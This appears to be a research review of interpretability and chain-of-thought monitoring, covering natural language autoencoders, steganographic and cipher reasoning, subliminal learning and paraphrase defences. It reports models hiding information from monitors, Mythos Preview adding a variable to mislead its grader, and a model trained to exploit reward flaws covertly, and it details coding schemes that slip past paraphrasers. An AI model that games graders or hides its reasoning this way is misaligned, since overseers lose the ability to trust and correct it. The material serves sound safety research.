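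If the reconstructor uses what the descriptions mean, false claims should help it less than true ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims and measured how much the reconstruction worsened. It worsened more on average when they deleted true claims than false ones, and among false claims, it worsened more when they deleted those related to the text. The differences were too noisy to judge a single claim by, but they are what one would expect if the literal content carries at least part of the information.

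A stricter test is to change a claim instead of deleting it. Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from descriptions of ordinary web text, replaced each with a false alternative, and checked whether the reconstruction got noticeably worse. It did for only about 2 percent of them. This figure is a lower bound, because in a control the method recovered a topic known to be in the state only 28 percent of the time. Most of the details seem to be missing from the state, since a linear probe was about a third as accurate on specific facts as on the general topic. The verbalizer seems to read the topic from the state and make up details to go with it.

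Dingeto's remedy is to train the target model so that small linear readers can recover chosen facts from its hidden states. In the template stories, the codes disappeared. In Pythia-160M, the share of stated words that occurred in the text rose from 6 to 44 percent. But patching the states barely changed the model's behaviour, so the training made the facts easier to read without making them more important to the computation.

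### Changing the planned rhyme

All these tests measure how well a description matches a state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed the target model's states, using a rhyming couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Earlier research had found that at the end of this line, Claude Haiku 3.5 already represents "rabbit" as a possible rhyme. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 also described a plan to end on "rabbit", and it invented quotations such as "Wearing my white jacket".

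The researchers edited the description of the state at the line break. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and the edited description into two states, and the difference between them, $\Delta$, gave a direction to push in:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

When the strength of the push, $\alpha$, was 0.5 or higher, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the couplet on "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time. Some of the other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

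This shows that the description's words can be turned into a change that affects the model roughly as intended. It is weaker evidence that the original description was right, because the direction comes from the reconstructor, which has learned what states go with the word "mouse". Pushing a model hard towards "mouse" could make it write "mouse" whatever it had planned.

Replacing the whole state is a better test. At the same line break, the researchers replaced the original state with one rebuilt from the edited description, so everything in the new state had passed through words. In Haiku 3.5, at the layer where earlier work had located the plan, this consistently produced "mouse". In Opus 4.6 it had no effect, perhaps because that model's plan is spread over several tokens or matters more at another layer. The Haiku result is the closest that work on natural language autoencoders has come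 to showing that a model uses a state as words, though it covers one couplet, and the model could still use the unaltered states at other positions.

In another experiment, the researchers steered the model without naming the desired output. The user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but according to the system prompt, even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers were "penalized" and pushed the state at one token in the direction given by the edit. This produced odd answers more often than a random push of the same kind. They take this as evidence that the description had captured what the model believed about its situation.

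Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influences the choice but think "belief" is too strong a word for it. The added direction carries the content of the edit, so the model might just be reacting as if a prompt had told it that even numbers were penalised. Adding the direction would also affect a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. The experiment was also sensitive to small changes in the prompt and did not replicate on the public version of the model.

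### Checks from outside the autoencoder

Some descriptions have led to findings that other methods could confirm. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the testers had rigged to return the wrong answer, 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and was using this stored answer. The researchers then traced which internal features had contributed to the output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and the model attended more strongly to this earlier result than to the tool's.

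The autoencoder also helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and before the prompt contained an obvious cue. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had been left in the original language. In both cases, the descriptions were right about something that mattered to the model's behaviour.

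Claims about what a model suspects are harder to confirm. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 had a chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. In the example, it declined without questioning the scenario in its written reasoning, but a description read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions indicated awareness of a test on 26 percent of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and on less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to share them.

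Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this measure by comparing tests with real use, pushing the model's states towards or away from a direction associated with being tested, and rewriting test prompts to look more realistic. The measure generally moved as expected. Šekrst and Geld object that a state that merely registers an artificial prompt or a benchmark's format would move in the same way. One control supports their caution. The measure flagged two of 50 internal coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations, with no particular sign that the model itself was being tested.

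### Starting from false descriptions

If the state determines what the verbalizer writes, the summaries used at the start of training should have little effect on what it writes afterward. A robustness experiment on Qwen2.5-7B tested this by changing those summaries and keeping the rest of training the same.

Some changes disappeared during reinforcement learning. When every summary ended with a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage, the sentence was gone from all descriptions within 100 steps. When Claude instead expressed a love of Carthage throughout the summaries, 9 percent of descriptions still mentioned the city after 100 steps and 0.6 percent after 200. The descriptions have a length limit, so words that don't help the reconstruction leave less room for words that do.

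False statements about the text persisted. The experimenters instructed Claude to make every statement in the summaries false, trained an autoencoder on those summaries, and compared it with one trained on normal summaries. Another Claude model judged each claim in the autoencoders' descriptions of 1,000 new texts. "Plausible" here means true of the text, since nobody knows the full truth about the state.

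| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before (%) | 21 | 0.08 |
| Plausible claims after (%) | 7.6 | 0.7 |

Reinforcement learning nearly closed the gap in reconstruction, but 99.3 percent of the claims remained implausible. It even made the normal autoencoder's claims less accurate. A reader could not tell from the final FVEs alone which autoencoder had learned from false summaries.

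The experimenters offer two explanations, and one of their texts illustrates both. It advertises a workshop on Latin American textile art and breaks off after "flour or wheat". Claude's false summary placed the craft's origins in Portuguese fishing villages and predicted that "barley" would come next, but correctly quoted "wheat" as the last word.

The reconstructor might need only a few true fragments like this last word. In earlier work, removing the final passage, which describes the last token, ruined the reconstruction, while removing the others barely affected it. The experimenters also trained an autoencoder on the final passages alone, which reached an FVE of 0.67. A judge who scores whole claims may also rate a correct quotation inside a false claim as false, so the 0.7 percent probably understates the amount of true information in the text.

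Alternatively, the false claims could work as a code. The mention of Portuguese fishing villages gives the wrong origin but still points to a traditional craft, and Claude may consistently make up different falsehoods for different kinds of text. The reconstructor could learn these patterns, somewhat as in subliminal learning, where a model picks up another model's preferences from seemingly unrelated data.

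The 0.67 from final passages alone favours the explanation based on true fragments, because it leaves little for the other passages to add. It doesn't rule out a code, since the final passages in the false summaries also mix a correct quotation with false claims. Dingeto's swap would help separate the two explanations. If a reconstructor trained on normal summaries could rebuild the states from the false descriptions, most of the information it used would be coming from the true fragments. If it failed while the original partner succeeded, a code would be more likely.

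The experiment covers one small, older model and used 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as the standard setup. Its normal autoencoder was also much less truthful than the one for Opus 4.6, and in Anthropic's models the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, so larger models may be less affected. But the Opus 4.6 autoencoder had an FVE of only 0.61, lower than both Qwen autoencoders, so a better reconstruction score doesn't indicate more truthful descriptions across models either.

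### Audits and monitoring at Anthropic

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its safety audits of Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them. In one training episode, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros, but it used one anyway and added a variable indicating that it had not. The autoencoder's descriptions of the model's hidden states presented the variable as a way to mislead whoever graded the task, a purpose the model's written output never mentioned.

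Anthropic tested how useful the tool is by having agents audit a version of Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. The model had been trained partly on documents about an invented Oxford study of flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers in training, and had learned to exploit those flaws and hide that it was doing so. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an autoencoder identified the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, and agents without one did so in less than 3 percent. Some of the autoencoder's descriptions named the Oxford study.

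In this experiment, the verbalizer was a copy of the altered model, so its weights contained knowledge of the invented study. Its descriptions could have come partly from that knowledge, even if the state being described contained much less. An auditor can discover the motive without separating the two sources, but anyone who wants to know what the model was using at a particular token has to separate them. The results also depended on the layer. Descriptions from autoencoders for a later layer mentioned individual biases of the model but never the underlying motive.

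Auditors often have to examine modified versions of a model, and training a new autoencoder for each takes a lot of compute. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that an existing autoencoder can be reused on lightly fine-tuned versions, though reconstruction got noticeably worse for their largest model. They also used it to describe the difference between a fine-tuned model's states and the original's. For most of their test models, these descriptions revealed a word that the model had learned to conceal.

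In May 2026, Anthropic advised reading the descriptions for recurring themes instead of single claims, and confirming important findings by other methods. The autoencoders were too slow for large-scale monitoring because they generated hundreds of tokens for every hidden state.

Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that by December, Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus from fully explaining neural networks towards safety work that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without written reasoning than earlier Claude models, which makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect hidden states directly. The team also investigates incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations often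 center on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

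## Encoded reasoning in readable text

A chain of thought needs no decoder, because every token in it is already a word or part of one. But ordinary English text can affect a model in ways that the meanings of its words don't explain. Encoded reasoning is reasoning that a text contains in a form its readers don't understand.

### Codes, private words and unwritten steps

In the crossword problem, a model may need the intermediate result 10 × 3 = 30. The table gives invented examples of four ways a reader could miss it.

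| | What the reader sees | Where the 30 is |
|---|---|---|
| Steganography | "Carmen likes big puzzles, so this takes a while" | in the choice of "big" over "large", "so" over "therefore" and similar pairs |
| Private meaning | "the crosswords make marinade" | in "marinade", which the model uses for 30 |
| Open cipher | "guvegl" | in the letters of "thirty", each moved 13 places along the alphabet |
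| Unwritten step | "She plays for 70 minutes" | only in the hidden states |

If the model encodes the 30 in its text through steganography, a private meaning or a cipher, the right edit to the text should change the answer. If the model leaves the step unwritten, the text has no encoded 30 to edit, and a monitor has to inspect the hidden states instead. A cipher is also easier to notice than steganography. Anyone can see that "guvegl" isn't English, so a developer can reject the output or investigate, whereas steganographic text looks ordinary.

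Researchers don't all define these categories the same way. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a taxonomy written because researchers kept misunderstanding each other, treats private jargon as a form of linguistic drift, along with clipped grammar and mixtures of human languages. It recommends against calling such drift steganography. It also has a category called dazzling, for text that uses the ordinary meaning of its words, rather than a code, to deceive the monitor into thinking bad behaviour is harmless.

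### What a choice between synonyms can carry

Suppose a chain of thought has 20 places where two synonyms fit equally well. The model can pick either word at each place, which gives $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ texts with the same meaning. Choosing one of them conveys

$$\log_2 2^{20} = 20 \text{ bits}$$

A whole number from 0 to 999 takes just under 10 bits, so the 20 choices can store two such numbers. The choices would take up about 1% of a 2,000-token chain.

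This assumes that the model would otherwise use both words equally often. If it normally writes "so" nine times out of ten, a code that needs "therefore" half the time would show up in a simple word count. A code that keeps the usual frequencies carries at most

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

per choice, or about 9 bits in total, which still distinguishes more than 600 values.

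Synonym choices can easily hold information, but using them to reason is harder. The model would have to choose each synonym according to its latest result and later recover that result from the words it had chosen, while still writing a text that makes sense.

### Penalising certain words

Training could reward such a code without anyone asking for one. *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?* describes how this could happen when the reward has a flaw that the model can exploit, the exploit is complicated enough that the model has to work it out in writing, and a monitor penalises chains of thought that reveal the exploit. A model that could reason about the exploit without the monitor noticing would then earn the highest reward.

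Skaf and colleagues tested a simple form of this pressure in 2025 by penalising chains of thought that contained certain strings. The model learned to substitute other text for those strings and kept solving the task by the same method. When the penalised strings all belonged to one class, the model also replaced members of the class that had not appeared in training, which shows that it had learned a general scheme and not just a list of substitutions.

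Skaf and colleagues call this steganographic. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, disagree, because the model only avoids the flagged words and doesn't hide its reasoning in a text about something else. A filter that looks for fixed strings would miss the substitutes, but a person reading the whole chain might well work them out. The result is more relevant to private meanings than to steganography, because a substitute that the model consistently uses in place of a penalised word has begun to mean something other than its dictionary meaning.

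Researchers at OpenAI had earlier trained a model against a monitor that judged its reasoning, and the model learned to obscure whatever the monitor penalised. As Schulz and colleagues point out, nobody showed that the model still used the suppressed reasoning to compute anything. It could have stopped reasoning about the exploit in words.

### Hiding a message and hiding a calculation

To hide a message, a model only has to put a value it already has into an innocent-looking text. Steganographic reasoning is harder because the model has to calculate with the hidden values. It must write one down, read it back, work out the next and hide that too. It is also the ability that would undermine chain-of-thought monitoring. If the necessity argument is right, long reasoning has to pass through the text, but a monitor may not recognise it there.

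In 2025, Zolkowski and colleagues found that frontier models could hide messages. Schulz and colleagues summarise that study's best result for hidden reasoning as a model tracking a yes-or-no value through a few updates. *NEST* (2026) similarly found that the frontier models it tested managed only the simplest schemes, such as acrostics, on toy counting tasks, though they were improving.

Schulz and colleagues compared how easily models learn each skill. In their main condition, a model answers an ordinary request while doing an unrelated calculation, and records each intermediate result in the way it formats the answer. In one comparison, the prompt supplies the numbers and the model only has to hide them. In another, the model does the calculation in an obvious code with no cover text. A second model, GPT-5-mini, rates how suspicious each answer looks. The researchers switched off the chain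 of thought and had the models do all of this in their visible answers, so that poor control over the chain of thought couldn't explain a failure.

A transformer can work out a running total in parallel across the tokens of the prompt, so a correct total doesn't prove that it used its notes. Schulz and colleagues therefore also used a shell game, in which a ball starts under one of five cups and a series of moves rearranges them. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, a transformer can follow the ball internally for only a limited number of moves, and in longer games it has to write down where the ball is.

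Eight frontier models received a description of the code and worked examples. Several could accurately hide numbers they were given without looking suspicious, but almost none could do the same with the steps of a calculation. Typically the first few values were right and the rest were no better than guesses. The models had probably worked out the first steps internally and then written them into the answer, which is only messaging, not reasoning in the code. On the shell game, no model did better with hidden notes than when it answered immediately. Schulz and colleagues also repeated Zolkowski and colleagues' experiment and concluded that the small gain reported there was probably not steganographic reasoning.

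Direct training on correct examples closed part of the gap. The table shows how many training steps six models needed to encode a running total with 95 percent accuracy.

| Model | Hiding given numbers | Hiding a calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | not within 10,000 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | not within 21,000 |
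| Inkling | 1,000 | not within 2,000 |

All the models learned the obvious code within 200 steps. The order was the same with reinforcement learning. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned the obvious code almost immediately and hidden messages in about a hundred steps, but on hidden reasoning it was stuck at 69 percent after 760 steps, where guessing gives 50 percent.

The exception was a puzzle about packing items of different weights, where the model tries several combinations and keeps the best. The puzzle doesn't determine which combinations to try, so the model can store numbers in that choice. With worked examples alone, GPT-5.5 tracked a yes-or-no value through 24 steps this way and got the final value right in 92 percent of cases, compared with 46 percent when it had to answer immediately. The other eight models failed. After about 20 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reached 100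 percent encoding accuracy. A much larger Qwen model started using the code described in its prompt even though it was rewarded only for the right final answer.

The researchers altered one value in a model's own text to check that the successful models used their hidden notes. After the first three or four steps, no model recovered the correct series. Some carried the error forward, as a model reading the notes would, and others lost track entirely. This intervention distinguishes hidden reasoning in the text from a model working out the answer elsewhere and only writing the results into its text. Schulz and colleagues call the evidence good but not conclusive, since a corrupted text also puts the model in an unusual situation.

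They suspect that hidden reasoning is hard because the model has to decode the last value, compute the next, encode it, and write a sensible word, all in a single pass through its layers. The packing puzzle removes the last step because any combination will do. If that is right, monitors should look closely at the arbitrary choices in agents' work, such as variable names in code. Prose leaves less room for hidden reasoning, but that limit may not hold for more capable models. The strongest training in the study went to small and mid-sized models, and within each setting the more capable models learned.

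### Reasoning in cipher

Models also reason poorly in ciphers, even though a cipher needs no cover text. Guo and colleagues tested this directly in 2025, and *NEST* cites their work as strong evidence that models can't reason in non-trivial ciphers without losing accuracy. Models quickly learned the obvious code in Schulz and colleagues' experiments, but that code only had to record one of a few symbols per step. With a cipher, the model must convert every word of its reasoning, including the parts it would normally write without effort.

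*Investigating encoded reasoning in LLMs* studied models that had to write their reasoning under unusual constraints on which tokens they could use. If the models had been translating their thoughts into the permitted tokens and then using those tokens, many transcripts should have been interpretable to a reader, and these should have had higher accuracy than the meaningless ones. The researchers found little sign of this beyond a few handpicked examples. Their best guess is that fitting the constraints competes with solving the problem for computation.

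Training can overcome some of the difficulty. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) trained a model to reason in ROT-13, the cipher in the "guvegl" example, and answer in English. They had tried prompting open models to do this, but it didn't work. They collected about 85,500 responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained for reasoning, converted the reasoning into ROT-13, and fine-tuned the model on the result.

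They then asked it for state capitals but described each state only indirectly, for example as the birthplace of the first American woman in space. To answer, a model has to identify Sally Ride and then California. The deciphered reasoning included the right person in 73.5 percent of cases and the right state in 83.7 percent.

Fang and Marks applied the logit lens to the hidden states and found that, in the middle-to-late layers, the top token was often the English word the model was about to spell out in ROT-13, most reliably around layer 58. They used this to reconstruct whole chains of thought without the key. For each position, they took the top token at that layer, kept it only if its score was high enough, and had a small language model turn the resulting list into a paragraph. A larger model then compared the paragraph with the true reasoning and rated the match fairly close.

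Here the hidden states are readable although the text isn't, the opposite of what people usually fear from hidden reasoning. As with Llama's "flower", the lens doesn't show that later layers use the English word as a word. The training also favoured readable hidden states. The ciphered texts were translations of the model's own English reasoning, and the fine-tuning was light, so the model could keep its English middle layers and add a cipher on top. Fang and Marks acknowledge that a code developed through reinforcement learning might not correspond to English words at all.

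### How much control models have over their reasoning text

To hide its reasoning, a model would need some control over what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) measured this control in 13 reasoning models. Each of more than 13,000 tasks combined a standard benchmark problem with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to use only lowercase letters, avoid certain words relevant to the problem, or end every sentence with a given word.

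The models followed the instructions in 0.1 to 15.4 percent of cases. They often noted in the chain of thought that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it, so the failures usually weren't due to misunderstanding. Larger models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning reduced it. In one small open model, reinforcement learning on mathematics cut control by more than a factor of ten. Telling models that someone was monitoring them increased control slightly. Prompts that a program had optimised for obedience helped with the kinds of instructions used in the optimisation, but much less with new kinds.

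A model that can't stick to lowercase letters when asked is unlikely to keep up a secret code if asked to. The finding is weaker evidence about codes that a model picks up in training. The models in Skaf and colleagues' experiment used substitute words because of a penalty, without being instructed to. OpenAI itself calls the test a proxy, because it measures obedience to users and not what a model with a goal of its own could do.

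The reassuring trend has also weakened. In March, further training had seemed to reduce control, but OpenAI's November study linked reinforcement learning to more of it. Both results may be right, since the sharp drop in March came from one small model trained only on mathematics. OpenAI tries to avoid grading chains of thought during training, but it accidentally did so in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability afterwards.

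Direct tests like these can also underestimate a model that refuses or holds back. Claude models, for example, often refused to attempt steganography in Schulz and colleagues' experiments, so most of those experiments left them out. In December 2026, Shiromani and co-authors tried an indirect test in *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects*. They aimed to use transfer learning, the effect that training on one task has on performance at another, to infer whether a given model can already reason in secret. A transfer effect from hiding messages alone, or from calculating in an obvious code alone, would not show this, because models can learn both skills and still be unable to combine them.

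### Preferences in lists of numbers

A text can also carry information that nobody meant to put there. Cloud and colleagues discovered one example, subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. One copy of a model, the teacher, receives an instruction such as "You love cats" and then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. They fine-tune another copy, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

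Why this should happen is easiest to see for a teacher that has acquired its preference through a small change in its weights. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights that both copies start from, $\theta_0 + \delta$ the teacher's weights, and $J$ the table of derivatives that shows how the outputs on the number lists respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original ones by about $J\delta$. A student that starts at $\theta_0$ and takes one small training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference changes its weights by

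$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,J^{\top}J\,\delta, \qquad \delta\cdot\Delta\theta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore moves at least partly in the same direction as the teacher, even though the training text is only about numbers. If that direction includes the preference for cats, the student acquires some of it. Cloud and colleagues gave a theoretical argument of this kind. It requires the student and teacher to start from the same weights, because in a model with different weights, the same change in the numbers would correspond to a different internal change.

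In the standard procedure, though, only the teacher's instructions change, not its weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the instruction works much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the hidden states. They calculated this vector as the average difference between the teacher's states with and without the instruction. When they removed this direction from the teacher's states while it wrote the lists, almost none of the preference transferred to the student. When they added the vector instead of giving the instruction, the student still acquired the preference. Fine-tuning had given the student a direction closely aligned with the vector, and resetting the student's states along that direction to their original values removed more than half of the preference.

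A steering vector for cats makes a model more likely to talk about cats, but it also slightly changes which numbers the model writes, and that effect differs from model to model. Blank and colleagues tested whether one model's vector for a preference made another model's number lists easier to predict. Vectors from OLMo, an open model, made Qwen's lists harder to predict. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a related reason why learning a preference from numbers depends on a shared base model. A student model can learn the right preference from a shift in the numbers only if it has the same internal structures that produced the shift.

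A shared starting point now seems to be a strong advantage but not a requirement. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what teacher and student had in common, using small models whose training history is public. For each combination, they counted the students that came to prefer the target animal more strongly than every control student did, and measured how much those students' preference had grown.

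| Teacher and student | Students above every control (%) | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, training data in a different order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, training data in the same order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and order | 19 | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14 | 2.5 |

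Part of the signal also comes from how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues counted how often the teacher began its lists with each number, then filled new lists with numbers drawn at random according to those frequencies. These lists kept 40 to 92 percent of the preference transfer in the Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 percent in the OLMo models. In earlier experiments on chat models, shuffling the numbers had largely destroyed the effect. The OLMo and chat models seem to depend more on where each number appears.

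The effect also disappears easily. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned students with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the original weights fixed. The preference transferred best when the addition was of medium size and disappeared when they trained all the weights, though Tang and colleagues got some transfer that way in a small Pythia model. The wording around the numbers also mattered. One Qwen student, fine-tuned with an opening line that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of its answers about favourite animals with that line and in 0.9 percent with Qwen's usual opening line.

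The number lists show that a text can influence a model through properties unrelated to its meaning. But the lists don't contain reasoning. The teacher doesn't calculate with the numbers, and the student changes gradually over thousands of examples rather than working out a message from one list. Cloud and colleagues found the same effect when students learned from code and from chains of thought. The practical risk is that a developer who trains a model on the reasoning of a closely related one may pass on traits that no one could find by reading that reasoning.

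### "Illusions" and "marinade"

The most suggestive cases from real products are words used in ways that don't fit their ordinary meaning. Schoen and colleagues reported in 2025 that OpenAI's reasoning models use words such as "illusions" and "marinade" this way in their chains of thought. The evaluator METR also noted "marinade" in GPT-5's reasoning. Fang and Marks remark that it is unclear why the models use words this way.

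Such a word could have acquired a private meaning. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever leads to right answers, and a single token that stands for a longer idea would let the model write less. The same few words keep recurring, which fits this explanation better than random noise. But a meaningless habit would also produce this repetition. If training rewards only the final answer, nothing pushes a model to drop a pointless word that happened to occur in successful attempts, and each success makes the word slightly more likely the next time.

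A third possibility is that the word marks the end of a step, or gives the model an extra token position to compute in, as a dot does in the filler experiments. The model would then use the word, but there would be no hidden content for a monitor to decipher.

So far the indirect evidence favours habit. Models reason badly in ciphers, and the strange transcripts in *Investigating encoded reasoning in LLMs* rarely seemed to carry usable meaning. Neither result is conclusive, because in both cases the researchers imposed the odd language, whereas "marinade" appeared without anyone asking for it. If the word has a private meaning, it should appear at similar points in similar problems, and replacing it with another word should change what the model does next. Rewording the text tests the second prediction. To test the first, researchers could decode the hidden states at "marinade" across many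 problems, as Fang and Marks did with their cipher, and check whether they yield the same concept each time.

By contrast, no one had observed steganographic reasoning in a production model when Schulz and colleagues wrote in September 2026. They offer three possible reasons: developers put little direct pressure on chains of thought, models have too little control over them, or the skill is too hard to learn. The lack of observed cases would be weak evidence on its own, since successful steganography looks like ordinary text. It is stronger when combined with the experiments, in which models mostly failed at hidden reasoning even when they were given the code. However, those experiments used models available in July, before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

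*astra is hard to monitor* discusses a drop in Astra's monitorability. Reasoning that Astra doesn't write down is a more likely explanation than reasoning encoded in its text, since OpenAI has direct evidence that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

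## Paraphrase as a test and a defence

In the crossword problem, a model might write "10 × 3 = 30, so the crosswords take half an hour". Another model could reword this as "Three crosswords at ten minutes each come to 30 minutes". A reader learns the same from both sentences. If the first model uses its reasoning as words, it should reach the answer 70 equally often from either version. If it reaches 70 less often from the reworded version, something in the original wording, perhaps the choice of "so" over "therefore", may have carried information the model needed.

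This paraphrase test assumes that the paraphraser preserves the text's meaning and changes everything else. No real paraphraser does both completely. One that drops a number lowers performance even if the text contained no code, and one that copies long passages leaves any code in them intact.

A developer can run the test on a finished model to find out whether its reasoning contains a code. The developer can also paraphrase the reasoning while the model runs or trains, so that the model reads only the reworded version. This defence can destroy a code that nobody has detected. Its value depends on how many hidden bits survive the rewording and how much the rewording harms reasoning that contains no code.

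### A code in the opening sentence

*Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) is the founding study of this defence. Roger and Greenblatt first trained a model to benefit from encoded reasoning. The model had to give the answer to a political question that the user would agree with, but a short biography only implied the user's politics. For example, if the user was born in 1950 and liked the president elected when they were 22, the model had to work out that the year was 1972, recall that the Republican Richard Nixon won that election, and choose the conservative answer.

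GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, could barely do this without writing down the steps. After fine-tuning on 2,000 examples of direct answers, it agreed with the user only 54 percent of the time. Roger and Greenblatt then assigned a different opening sentence to each of the 18 presidential elections from 1952 to 2020. The sentence for 1972 was "To finalize my beliefs, I will deliberate over the matter at hand." When they fine-tuned the model to start with the sentence for the right year and then answer without any other reasoning, agreement rose to 80 percent.

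A reader would take the opening for an empty phrase, but the choice among 18 such sentences can encode which of 18 years the model has worked out, or about 4.2 bits. As a control, another model learned to start with one of the 18 sentences at random. It did no better than the model that answered directly, so extra tokens don't explain the gain.

Roger and Greenblatt had to teach the model this code, and it still failed to learn it in two of the six training runs. The code also stores only one result. For a longer hidden calculation, the model would have to read and update the code at every step, which Schulz and colleagues later found much harder for models to learn.

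### How many bits survive a paraphrase

Models in 2023 showed no sign of inventing such codes, so there were no natural examples to test a defence on. Roger and Greenblatt instead built the strongest codes they could and measured how much of a message hidden with each code survived paraphrasing.

Each trial starts with a question and a random string of $n$ bits. An encoding program, which can call a language model, answers the question and hides the string in the answer. The paraphraser rewrites the answer, and a decoding program tries to recover the string. A judge model rates the answer before the rewrite, because a code that ruins answers would not survive training, and again afterwards, because paraphrasing is no use as a defence if it ruins the answer.

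If the decoder recovers the whole string in a fraction $f$ of trials, the estimated capacity of the code is

$$C = n - H(f) - (1-f)\log_2(2^n-1)$$

where $H(f) = -f\log_2 f - (1-f)\log_2(1-f)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether a trial succeeds.

The capacity equals $n$ if decoding always works and zero if the decoder only guesses. If a 4-bit string is decoded correctly half the time, the formula gives about 1 bit rather than 2, because the receiver can't tell which strings are right. The formula also treats a nearly correct string as worthless, which makes the estimate too low. However, two other ways of estimating capacity gave similar results.

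| Code | Where the message is | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | one of 16 opening phrases | 4 |
| Age | an age from 0 to 63 that the model claims to have | 6 |
| Acronym | six characters, usually as an invented acronym or name | 30 |
| Free choice | wherever the model decides to put it | 30 |
| Two watermarks | small changes in how often certain tokens appear | varied |

In most experiments, GPT-4 wrote the coded answers and GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased them. The paraphraser has to be the weaker model because a model that could read the code might also reproduce it. Roger and Greenblatt either told the paraphraser to keep the answer's meaning, or showed it the question too and told it to keep only what was relevant to answering it.

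Some codes carried several bits per answer without noticeably lowering its quality. After paraphrasing, they almost always carried less than 2 bits per answer, which Roger and Greenblatt convert to about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Only the codes that harmed the answers most still carried more than 1 bit.

A 2,000-token chain of thought is about eight kilobytes long, so this limit would still allow about 24 hidden bits. If a paraphraser rewrites every kilobyte before the model continues, each piece can pass on only about three bits, enough to distinguish eight values. Roger and Greenblatt conclude that encoded reasoning would become mostly useless. That is plausible for a long calculation but not for a single decision, such as their own example of choosing between a liberal and a conservative answer, which takes one bit.

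The limit was also measured on particular codes and is not a mathematical bound. The encoding programs had advantages a model would lack, such as a scheme agreed with the decoder in advance. But a model given long reinforcement learning might find irregularities in language that no human designer would think of.

Acronyms show why some messages get past a paraphraser. Suppose the paraphraser and the model that uses the code each recognise a hidden message with probability $q$, independently of each other. The code then carries roughly

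$$n\,q\,(1-q)$$

bits past the paraphraser. For a 30-bit message and $q = 0.9$, that is still 2.7 bits. Roger and Greenblatt therefore had another model flag suspicious answers. When the encoder checked its answers against this model and replaced the suspicious ones with harmless answers, acronyms still got about 2 bits through without a penalty for suspiciousness.

Some details that could hide a message are also hard for a paraphraser to change. It may identify a large prime number in cryptographic code as a possible message, yet be unable to produce another suitable prime. It may also be unable to determine whether two function calls can be safely swapped. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising text that is hard to paraphrase, for example by requiring standard examples and primes from a common library.

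### Testing Claude's reasoning

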